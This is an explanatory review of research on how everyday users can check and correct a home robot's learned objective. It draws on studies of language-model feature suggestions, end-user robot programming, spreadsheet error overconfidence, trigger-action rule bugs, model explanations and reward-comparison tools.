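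No users checked the features that ALGAE produced. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues also decided when to stop by comparing runs on the true features, which a robot at home would not have. They suggest that a person could decide instead, but warn that the method works only if the language model's assumptions match what the user wants. A model would probably infer that someone is protecting a phone, but might not infer the same about a folded napkin.

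### When the instruction is vague

People often leave out part of what they mean. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration to work out which one the user means. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

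A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to the instruction. During training, the system randomly changes the numbers marked irrelevant and penalises the robot's reward function if the score changes. For an instruction about the laptop, moving the person should not change the score. When the language model made mistakes, this worked better than deleting the irrelevant numbers, because the robot could still learn from a number that the model had wrongly marked irrelevant.

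The rewritten instructions included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also measured how well the model marked the relevant numbers:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Rewritten by the model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, the model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Language models may therefore be better at putting the right features on the list than at keeping the wrong ones off. A user reviewing the model's choices would often be looking for features to remove.

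Hwang and colleagues found that a method that only fed the instruction into the reward network needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. But two experts gave the demonstrations on the real robot, and software generated the vague instructions. Each instruction was about a single feature, while ordinary users may be vague about several things at once. One advantage of this approach is that it produces a sentence, such as "Stay away from the table", that a user can read and object to before the robot acts.

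### Correcting a robot in ordinary words

The FLEX study, described earlier, comes closest to testing whether people can correct a robot's objective through a language model. But its participants could judge the result by comparing it with a display of the correct path, which users at home wouldn't have.

In most related studies, people use language to write a program, which tells the robot what to do rather than how to score its behaviour. In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) recruited 12 people aged 23 to 67 with no more than beginner-level experience of robotics or programming. The participants asked a simulated care robot to rearrange objects, prepare a meal and feed a person, and could send as many instructions as they wanted. In one version, a second language model checked each program before the robot ran it, and the system saved useful sequences of actions for later. This version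 improved success and usability compared with a single model writing the code, and required less effort from users.

After each instruction, participants saw the actions the robot had used and an explanation in plain language. They could check both, but the explanation also came from the system, and the second model could misinterpret a request in the same way as the first. Woods and Seifi note that an earlier system, Alchemist, often produced unreliable code and that novices had trouble writing effective instructions for it.

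*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) checks the robot's motion instead of its code. After a language model writes a program, the software checks for collisions, excessive speed, places where the arm could pinch somebody and other dangers. It explains any problem and offers a "Fix" button that has the model revise the program. Eighteen people programmed a real robot arm using a language model either with these checks or without them. The checks reduced safety violations and improved how well the robot carried out the tasks.

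The researchers also tried putting the safety rules in the language model's instructions and asking it to review its own code. Across three tasks, the resulting programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.7 when separate software checked the motion. Three tasks is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's own review.

These checks work because an arm that moves too fast is dangerous no matter who owns it, but the user has to judge how far a cup should stay from a phone.

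### Can users check what they can't read?

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people could judge code from a description. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science read plain-language accounts of how an AI had analysed sales data. The researchers warned them with every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the best performers. Participants still often missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot.

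Participants were better at noticing the AI's errors than its omissions. When it chose new variables to help predict sales, nobody identified the ones it should have added. Most participants also failed to notice that its explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, although people in marketing know this matters. This suggests that users may struggle to spot a missing feature by reading a list.

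In a second survey of 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the accounts into clear steps. This helped people notice a simple mistake, in which the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, but many were too technical for participants to evaluate.

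The conditions were favourable because the researchers had checked that each account matched the code. A robot's language model might write the straight-line version of the feature, which lets the cup pass over the phone, but describe it as "keeps the cup away from the phone", which would match the user's request perfectly. But a robot's owner may find it easier to picture a cup passing over a phone than to evaluate a statistical method.

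Language helps when a feature is missing because users can ask for things that no existing slider covers, but it also makes it harder for them to see what they have changed. A user who raises a weight from 2 to 6 knows exactly what the edit was, even if they misjudge its effect. After asking a model to protect the phone, the same user may not know what the robot now measures, how strongly that counts, or whether the model also changed something else.

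Combining words with feature traces could avoid some of this uncertainty. The user would identify the phone in a sentence, then move the arm from several heights above it to a comfortable distance away. The traces would show the robot that height doesn't matter and how much distance is enough, and the user wouldn't have to read any code.

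## Do people know when they have got it wrong?

People often don't know when they have made a mistake. In the best-measured case, students working alone on spreadsheets estimated, on average, an 18 per cent chance that they had made an error, but 86 per cent of them had made one. A warning about past error rates made people less confident and probably more accurate. The evidence on robots is thinner, partly because researchers have mostly asked people to rate their confidence on short scales, which are hard to compare with a success rate. Explanations can help people notice a fault, but people have also been willing to recommend a faulty model while looking at a display that showed the fault.

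### What a confidence rating can show

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 80 per cent sure about each of many edits is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of those edits work. An overconfident owner may stop checking the robot too early, while an underconfident one may keep changing weights that were already right.

An average rating reveals little about calibration. In the study of 409 robot programmers, people who wrote only goals had an average confidence of 4.05 out of 5 and got 60 per cent of their programs right. That looks like overconfidence. But suppose ten people each write one program, six of the programs work and the average rating is 4. The individual ratings could look like any of these:

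| Group | Ratings from the six who succeeded | Ratings from the four who failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Unaware | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Misled | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 |

In the aware group, everyone whose program failed had doubts, so a prompt to recheck any program rated 3 or lower would catch every failure. In the unaware group, the ratings don't help identify which programs to recheck. In the misled group, the people who most need to check are the most certain. The robot programmers could have been like the aware group, since the wrong programs would have averaged about 2.6 if every correct one got a 5. To find out, a researcher has to compare each person's confidence with that person's own results.

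The scale is a problem too, because a 4 might mean "60 per cent sure" to one person and "95 per cent sure" to another. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, points out this problem with earlier research and asks people for a probability instead.

Even well-calibrated probabilities may not show which programs are wrong. If ten people each say there is a 60 per cent chance their program is right, and six programs are right, the group is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't show which four are wrong. Confidence is a useful guide only if people are also less confident when their program is wrong.

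Two of the robot studies described earlier suggest that people's confidence varies in this way. People who taught new features better than average were more certain of success, and people who predicted a robot's path tended to be less confident about harder layouts. Neither result shows whether people were too confident overall.

### Errors in people's own spreadsheets

Building a spreadsheet is a little like writing an objective, because people with no training in programming fill in the entries, the software combines them, and a wrong entry can still produce a plausible total. Researchers can measure the errors exactly by giving people a problem with a known answer.

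In a 1987 experiment that Panko describes, Brown and Gould asked nine highly experienced spreadsheet users to build three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63 per cent contained errors, and every participant made at least one. On average, they still rated themselves "quite confident", or 4 on a scale of 5. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an error rate of 44 per cent when errors of omission are excluded, so five of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong only because something was missing. *What We Know; What We Think* (2008) reports errors in 51 per cent of spreadsheets across a set of experiments, even though most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells.

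Panko's own first experiment involved 80 students of business information systems who had all taken courses on using spreadsheets. They built a spreadsheet of a company's two-year income statement, 35 of them working alone and 45 in teams of three. Afterwards, they estimated the probability that their spreadsheet contained an error. Those working alone gave an average estimate of 18 per cent, but 86 per cent of them had made an error. The teams' average estimate was 13 per cent, and 27 per cent of the teams had made one.

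The averages alone show overconfidence here. Even if everyone with a correct spreadsheet had put the chance of an error at zero, the average estimate among people with incorrect ones could have been no more than 21 per cent (18 ÷ 0.86). Evidently, most people who made an error did not suspect it. Teams were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer errors, not because they were less confident.

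Students in one class were also still overconfident after Panko showed them the results. When he asked which of those who had worked alone thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

### A warning before people start

Panko's second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, an income statement and a bid for building a wall. Before they started, 28 of them read that 80 per cent of earlier students had got the income statement wrong and 40 per cent had got the wall bid wrong.

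| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Average estimated chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| People who got both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The warning clearly reduced confidence at the start (p = 0.008), but the difference after building was not statistically significant (p = 0.070). The gain in accuracy is encouraging but uncertain, because it rests on about seven of 28 people compared with two of 27. The reported test statistic, z = −1.78, corresponds to p = 0.04 if a warning could only help and p = 0.08 if it could also do harm.

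Panko concludes that both groups were far too confident, since 93 per cent of the unwarned students and 75 per cent of the warned ones got at least one of their two spreadsheets wrong. But the students estimated the chance of an error in a single spreadsheet. If errors are independent, the warned students' estimate of 43 per cent per spreadsheet implies a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.57²) of getting at least one of the two wrong, so they may have been fairly close to the truth. The same calculation gives 52 per cent for the unwarned students, who were still far too confident. One person's errors are probably not independent, which would make both figures somewhat lower.

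Students also underestimated how small risks add up. On average, they put the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5 per cent. The model solution for the income statement had 42 cells, so at that rate the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.875⁴², or 99.6 per cent, far above their estimates for the whole spreadsheet. The same arithmetic applies to a robot's objective. If each of ten entries independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the list has a 40 per cent chance of containing an error.

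An editor for a robot's objectives could easily show a similar warning, such as a note on how often people get a certain kind of edit wrong. But the warning would not show users which entry to check, and the designer would need a reliable error rate to quote.

Detailed feedback should work better than a general warning. Panko cites research finding that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they regularly learn how often they are wrong. Expert bridge players, who analyse the result of each hand, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but don't need to analyse them, and are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else. A robot's owner may be more like the dealer, watching the robot carry cups every day without learning that the laptop weight is wrong.

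### Looking for errors in finished work

People also miss many errors when they are looking for them. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals inspecting a spreadsheet found 63 per cent of the errors, while teams of three found 83 per cent. Teamwork helped most with the errors that were hardest to find.

Experience seems to help people find errors less than one might expect. Panko describes a study in which experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10 per cent found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60 per cent found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. In another study, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but did not find more errors.

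Once people have found an error, they can usually correct it. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes an experiment by Burnett and colleagues in which people who followed a systematic testing method corrected between 92 and 96 per cent of the errors they found. The figure excludes errors they never found, but it suggests that designers of an editor for robot objectives should put more effort into revealing faults than into making the controls easier to use.

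A second person could also help catch some faults in a robot's objective. A relative might notice that the laptop weight has the wrong sign or that a wooden bowl is on the list. But the relative can't tell whether a weight of 2 or 5 better matches how much the owner worries about the laptop.

### Rules that people misread

People may also approve a faulty instruction because they misunderstand what it will do. A smart-home user might write the trigger-action rule "if the temperature falls below 20 degrees, turn on the heater" and expect the heater to run whenever the room is cold. But "falls below" describes a momentary event. If the room is already at 18 degrees when the user saves the rule, the heater will stay off until the temperature next drops from above 20 degrees to below it, which may take hours. *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak,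 2015) reports two user studies on how this difference between events and lasting states affects the rules people write.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) tested misreadings more broadly. The researchers identified ten types of bug, involving the order in which rules run, their timing, and what users wrongly expect the system to do. They showed 153 people online rules, half of which had bugs, and asked them to predict what would happen. For most types, people found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour correctly when it had a bug.

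This matters for editing because people have to predict what a rule will do before they can judge whether it does what they want. Someone who wants the heater on and wrongly expects the rule to turn it on will have no reason to doubt the rule. The participants read rules the researchers had written, so the results don't show how often people overlook bugs in rules they write themselves.

Success also depends heavily on the problem. In a separate survey of 447 people about smart-home rules, more than 90 per cent wrote an appropriate safety policy for some scenarios, but nobody did for others. Participants' views of what counted as a fault also differed from the checking software's criteria, and they did not necessarily mind the patterns it flagged as undesirable.

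In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had thirty participants spend a total of 84 hours in a simulated house with rules that were nearly right. In one case, the rules were supposed to keep a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Participants had to notice the problem, find its cause, change the rules and check that the change worked as intended. Without extra tools, they often could not fix the rules.

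Some people had difficulty describing a fault they had just seen. In a pilot, participants saw the shade open at the wrong time but often did not know whether to modify "open the shade" or "close the shade". Zhang and colleagues point out that rules in a real home might trigger only a couple of times a day, so a fault could take days or weeks to appear, which is partly why they used a simulator. A robot's owner would have to wait for the fault, and each day without one could make a wrong edit seem more trustworthy.

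### Seeing the fault and accepting it

Showing people how a model works does not necessarily make them more critical of it. In the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes less. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) notes that its participants could predict the outputs of a model with two features but not of one with eight, and could not correct the mistakes of either.

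This may be because following a calculation distracts people from checking whether its inputs make sense. Someone who opens the cup-carrying robot's objective can confirm that path B's total is 13 + 2 × 1 = 15, lower than A's or C's, but that doesn't show whether 2 is the right weight.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether people could recognise a faulty image classifier from heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the model's answer. In a technical test without users, they trained a network on photographs in which every bird had the sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and when shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, it still classified the pictures correctly 97 per cent of the time. The heat maps revealed its reliance on the backgrounds by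 highlighting them.

The researchers then asked 54 people to imagine that they were testing dog-breed classifiers for a company that sold them. Participants saw photographs, the models' answers and one of three kinds of heat map. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". These are the median ratings for three of the models:

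| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds | Model trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With two of the three heat maps, people rated the model that relied on backgrounds lower than the sound one. With the third, the median rating was the same for both. Most participants said that the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they disagreed on how much this mattered. Their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model.

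Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because those models gave wrong answers. Adebayo and colleagues note that participants may have relied on the answers because they already knew something about dog breeds, and that they might rely more on explanations in a less familiar task. A robot's owner usually has similar knowledge and can see, for example, that a cup is too close to a laptop. The owner is therefore likely to judge the robot by what it does, even with the weights on the screen. This can reveal a fault that already affects the robot's path, but not a spurious feature that has had no effect so far.

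### Following the highlights

Arora and colleagues tested whether explanations gave people knowledge they could use. They recruited 173 online workers in the United States and showed them hotel reviews that one of two models had classified as genuine or fake. One was a simple model that added up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural network for language. Both models were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, while people can detect fake reviews only about 60 per cent of the time.

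Participants first guessed the model's verdict on a hotel review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its verdict, without changing what the review said about the hotel. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. Some groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's verdict, but only in the training rounds. Participants edited the text that went into the model, not the model itself, so the task differs from editing a robot's learned objectives.

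| Model | Highlights during training | Verdicts guessed correctly | Drop in confidence, training | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 53% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Simple | The model's own weights | 55% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| Neural | None | 57% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Neural | LIME | 56% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 57% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Neural | Weights of a simple imitation | 61% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
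| Neural | The same, with a list of cue words | 56% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

The drops are in percentage points. LIME and integrated gradients are popular ways to explain a single decision by a neural network. For the last two groups, the researchers trained a simple model to imitate the network and used the simple model's weights instead. The list of cue words showed the 20 words that the simple model most strongly associated with each verdict.

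None of the displays significantly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. Seeing the simple model's weights helped people a great deal while the weights were on the screen, but most of the benefit disappeared once they were removed. Arora and colleagues describe the remaining advantage of about three points as significant, although its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0. For the neural network, the list of cue words clearly helped people in the test rounds, but LIME and integrated gradients did not.

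People tended to edit the highlighted words whether or not this worked. With LIME, 67 per cent of the first words they replaced were among the fifth with the strongest highlights, compared with 47 per cent with the imitation's weights and about 20 per cent if they had chosen at random. But editing the words that LIME highlighted reduced the model's confidence less. The display whose highlights people followed most was therefore one of the least useful. An editor for a robot's objectives could mislead the robot's owner in the same way if it highlighted the wrong entry.

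### Why a wrong objective can look right

The evidence that too much information gets in people's way is fairly strong. People did worse with eight features than with two in the apartment study, and users of AutoCoder, the program that categorised passages of text, did not improve it when they had every display. These results concern understanding and performance. It is less clear whether overload also makes people too confident, since a crowded screen might just as easily make them doubt themselves.

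A tidy appearance can raise confidence without good reason. Panko describes a 1996 experiment by Reithel and colleagues, who showed people short and long spreadsheets with good or poor formatting. People were much more confident in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in the others, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.

A plausible name might have the same effect on a robot's feature, since "closeness to phone" sounds right whichever distance the code measures. Researchers could test this conjecture by showing two groups the same faulty feature, with a clear name for one group and a technical name for the other, and comparing how many people in each group approve it.

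A successful run is weak evidence if the fault appears only in unusual situations. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues planted such a fault in a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative (*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, 2021). They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data. The model then did no better than chance on reviews containing the word, but these made up less than 3.3 per cent of the total. Someone who read ten random reviews would have at most a 29 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 90 for a 95 per cent chance.

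This shows how easily a fault can stay hidden, but because no users took part, it doesn't show how people react to a good run. The study of the pose editor comes closer to showing that, since its novices were satisfied after testing their programs in only one arrangement. A home user may have even less chance of finding a rare fault than the random reviews suggest, because the table looks the same every morning.

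Correcting mistakes may make people too confident. Across both groups in Panko's second experiment, participants' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49 per cent before building to 38 per cent afterwards. Panko argues that people remember the errors they have fixed but cannot know how many remain, so fixing several feels like evidence of skill. That is plausible, but finishing the task might have had the same effect, and the experiment did not compare people who had fixed many errors with people who had fixed few.

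### Short and faithful explanations

Designers still have reason to show users a robot's objective. Some of the most useful explanations have been short and accurate, such as EluciDebug's initial list of ten words or the name of the feature a robot was unsure about. The route comparisons that Sukkerd and colleagues tested made people more accurate as well as more confident.

The results for the simple review model also fit this view. Its highlights showed the model's actual weights, and people made much better edits while the highlights were visible. This is a reason to keep the explanation on the screen while users make a change, instead of showing it only once in a tutorial.

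A short explanation can be exact only if the model is small. A robot with four weights can show all of them, but a short list of reasons for a large neural network has to be a simplification. In the hotel experiment, the imitation that helped people most agreed with the neural network on 88 per cent of reviews, so its cue words were good general advice. The two disagreed on the other 12 per cent, and nothing on the screen showed people which reviews those were.

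## Which tools help people check an edit before the robot acts on it?

Several tools have helped people judge a reward function. Practitioners chose the better of two rewards 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and at least 93 per cent of the time when software also scored each one against a ranking of example runs. Online workers set better weights, and took about half as long, when they handled one scene at a time. People with little or no computer science training found almost twice as many of a text classifier's mistakes when it suggested which messages to check. But none of these people were correcting a robot's learned objective, and some could see the right answer.

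### Scoring an edit against a ranking

A user who can't say what a weight should be may still know which of two runs is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of several runs with the ranking that the reward function gives them. If there are no ties, the formula is:

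score = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

A score of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

In their example, a self-driving car gets 10 points for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option, risky driving, arrives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes the other 10 per cent. It averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Watching the run with the highest reward would not reveal this fault, because arriving safely comes first in both rankings.

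The score can also register an edit that leaves the robot's path unchanged. Suppose the cup-carrying robot has learned a laptop weight of 2, but the user's own trade-off is 5. The user ranks paths A, B and C from the original table and a fourth path, E, with a length of 15 and a closeness of 2. These are the total penalties:

| Laptop weight | A | B | C | E | Order, best first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
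| 5 (the user's) | 30 | 18 | 20 | 25 | B, C, E, A | 1 |
| 2 (learned) | 18 | 15 | 20 | 19 | B, A, E, C | 0 |
| 2.8 (edited) | 21.2 | 15.8 | 20 | 20.6 | B, C, E, A | 1 |

Raising the weight from 2 to 2.8 leaves the robot on path B but raises the score from 0 to 1. From the higher score, the user can tell that the edit went in the right direction, but not that the weight is now right. If somebody moves the laptop, as in the earlier example, the direct path's total is 21.2 and the detour's is 21.6, so the robot still takes the direct path, which this user dislikes. The score depends on which runs the user ranks, and with these four, weights of 2.8 and 5 get the same score.

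Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking different kinds of runs. They generated their runs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In a version of Booth and colleagues' small food-and-water grid, scores based on 12 runs correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

They tested the score on that grid with 11 people who had studied, researched or worked with reinforcement learning. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards. With the rewards alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of participants did no better than chance. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen. Participants picked the better reward 93 per cent of the time with the score, and 95 per cent with the score and a chart comparing the rankings.

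The participants were not novices, and the ranking was unusually reliable because the researchers generated it from the same measure of success that they later used to decide which reward was better. A user at home would have to rank the runs, which takes time that the study did not count. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score could be misleading if the ranking misrepresents what the person wants.

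*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up, studies a task closer to editing. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander, trying to match an expert's preferences. After every change, they all saw how the new weights scored 15 pairs of runs, and six of them also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of test runs on average, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

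The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but the groups were very small. Given the spread of results among the five people without the score, one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never. People with the score still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it, though they reported a lower workload.

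The score may need more comparisons in a complicated task. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict which rewards would train better drivers in a racing game, with an AI model judging pairs of drivers. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 judgements. A ranking of 12 runs contains 66 comparisons (12 × 11 ÷ 2), which was enough in the small grid but might not be in a kitchen.

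### Setting the weights one scene at a time

An edit that fixes one scene often breaks another, so the user goes back and forth between them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) avoided this by letting people choose weights for each scene separately and having the robot work out a common set.

Suppose a user whose trade-off is 5 sets the laptop weight to 2 on the original table and stops there because the robot takes path B. In the scene with the moved laptop, the user raises the weight to 10 and the robot takes the detour. Neither weight works in both scenes, because 2 produces the direct path in the second scene and 10 sends the robot all the way round by path C in the first.

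The robot treats each setting as evidence that the user likes the resulting path, not that the number itself is right. Path B is the best path on the original table for any weight between 1 and 7, and the detour is best in the second scene for any weight above 3, so weights between 3 and 7 are consistent with both choices.

The actual calculation uses probabilities instead of sharp cut-offs. It assumes that the probability that a person chooses certain weights for a scene is proportional to exp(β × the true score of the path those weights produce), where β again measures how reliably people choose well. The robot multiplies the probabilities for all the scenes to find which common weights are most plausible, then plans with the average.

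Ratner and colleagues tested this with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They selected workers by approval rating, not technical skill. Thirty people used sliders to set weights for five grid maps. Another 60 set weights for a simulated robot arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table. For each scene, the researchers showed the path the robot should take, and people adjusted the sliders to match it.

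Setting weights scene by scene took 51.4 per cent less time, on average, than finding one set that worked in every scene. It also reduced the robot's regret (the gap between its path's score and the best possible score) by 69.8 per cent in new scenes. Some of this improvement could have come from the robot's calculation rather than from better weights, so the researchers also applied the calculation to the weights people had chosen for all the scenes at once. The scene-by-scene method still led to significantly lower regret.

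The advantage was clearest when each scene contained three or four of the five features. With only two, finding the weights was easy either way, and with all five, each scene was nearly as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five scenes but not with three, seven or nine. People also finished faster when many different weights produced the right path, but the robot learned less from those scenes.

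These experiments are the best evidence that people recruited without regard to expertise can set useful weights with a slider. But participants set the weights from scratch and could see the path they were aiming for, which a person at home would have to imagine. An editor for learned objectives could borrow the method by storing each edit with the scene in which the user made it. If a user raised the laptop weight to 10 after somebody moved the laptop, the robot would then treat the edit as evidence about that scene, without overriding what it had learned at the original table.

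### Choosing which cases to check

Checking several scenes helps only if at least one of them exposes the fault. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, studied how software can pick cases likely to expose faults for people who aren't trained in testing. Their classifier sorted messages into four topics. It could recommend checking the messages it was least confident about, those least like its training messages, or those with the fewest informative words.

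Forty-eight people, none of them computer science majors, looked for a classifier's mistakes in sets of 200 messages. The classifier was 85 per cent accurate, so each set contained 30 mistakes. Each person spent 10 minutes with each of the three kinds of recommendation and 10 minutes with a version that had none.

| Messages the software recommended | Average number of mistakes found |
|---|---|
| Least confident | 12.2 |
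| Least like the training messages | 10.3 |
| Fewest informative words | 10.0 |
| No recommendations | 6.5 |

All three kinds of recommendation helped significantly. Recommending uncertain cases worked best overall, but it misses mistakes the classifier makes with confidence. For example, the classifier confidently filed a short question about the Mission Aviation Fellowship under computers instead of religion. Only 9 of 24 people found this mistake when the software recommended uncertain messages, but 19 of 23 did when it recommended messages with few informative words.

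For the cup-carrying robot, a scene is uncertain when the two best paths have almost the same total. A scene unlike the demonstrations might contain a moved laptop or a new object. An editor should probably offer both kinds of scene, because a robot that has learned to avoid a wooden bowl may show no uncertainty about avoiding it.

When people marked a message as correctly sorted, the software also approved similar ones, so an average of 55 actions covered 117 messages. These automatic approvals were right 92 per cent of the time, but automatic rejections were right only 19 per cent of the time. If the same holds for robots, a good path in one scene would be fair evidence about similar scenes, but a bad path would be weaker evidence of what the robot gets wrong elsewhere. Groce and colleagues stress that their tool finds mistakes but doesn't repair them.

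A robot can also invent the scenes in which people compare its behavior. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns weights from people's choices between pairs of runs. It draws several sets of weights that fit the choices so far, plans the best run for each, and picks the pair it should learn most from. It also searches for surroundings that make the comparison more informative, for example by moving objects on a table or changing the terrain in front of a delivery robot. In the user study, people preferred CRED to earlier methods and reported a lower mental workload.

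In the cup example, such a search would find something like the moved laptop, which reveals a difference between weights of 2 and 5 that doesn't show up with the original table layout.

Another approach is to show people how the robot acts in critical situations, where the choice of action matters most. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) lists work on these situations by Huang and colleagues among the ways to verify a robot's reward, but notes that such methods don't improve it. A designer would also have to choose situations that matter to the user, because a robot may strongly prefer one path past a bowl over another when its owner doesn't care.

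### Comparing the robot before and after

Tung and colleagues search for differences between possible rewards in order to teach the robot. An editor could use the same kind of search to check an edit, with the old and new weights as the two possibilities. The user would then see the robot's path before and after the change, in scenes where the change matters. For the user whose trade-off is 5, the comparison might look like this:

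| Laptop weight | Original table | Laptop moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (before) | Path B | Direct path |
| 2.8 | Path B | Direct path |
| 5 | Path B | Detour |
| 8 | Path C | Detour |

Someone who checked only the original table would think that raising the weight to 5 had done nothing. If they checked only the moved laptop, they would accept a weight of 8, because the robot takes the detour, and would discover later that it now goes all the way round at the original table. The preview therefore has to include scenes the robot already handled well, along with the one that prompted the edit. Programmers test software the same way after a fix, to check that they haven't broken something else.

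A paired preview should also be easier to interpret than a single rollout. In Merker and colleagues' study, participants often blamed the wrong feature after seeing a single rollout. If only one weight differs between two runs, that weight must account for the change. The user still has to decide which run is better, and may favour the new one because it is new. An editing tool could reduce this risk by hiding which run came from the edit until the user has chosen. It could also show incremental changes and make failed edits easy to undo, as EluciDebug does.

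Recent user studies have tested previews mainly as part of teaching robots. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people ranked a robot's motions for handing over objects and for social tasks. At any time, they could press a button to see the motion that scored best under the reward the robot had inferred so far. This is a practical way to check a learned objective without reading it. However, the experiment compared three methods of choosing motions to rank, so it doesn't show how much the button helped or whether people used it to spot faults.

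Another comparison keeps the reward the same and changes the run. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, generates a pair of short runs and shows the learned reward's score for each. In one example, a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. The two scores together suggest that the reward discourages swerving, which would be hard to tell from either one alone. Because the method compares scores, it can also explain a neural network that has no readable weights.

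Wehner tested the explanations on a statistical model that stood in for a person. The model learned a substantial amount about how the reward would score other runs, but not everything. This shows that the pairs contain useful information, but not that people can extract it. People may also read things into a pair that aren't there. The swerving car, for instance, might have lost points for leaving its lane, for turning the wheel or for driving further.

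### Accepting or rejecting the robot's reasons

Mahmud and colleagues propose checking the robot's reasons instead of its path. In their main example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so the car might learn any of four rules that fit what the drivers did: stop for people only, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

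A tester can examine the car's explanation of a familiar scene, such as a person with two dogs. The explanation shows how much each feature contributed to the score. If dogs contribute very little by themselves, the car may not stop for a stray dog, and the tester can discover this without putting a dog in the road. The tester compares this explanation with one from another reward that also fits the data, and rejects the first. The software then keeps only the rewards whose explanations match the tester's choice.

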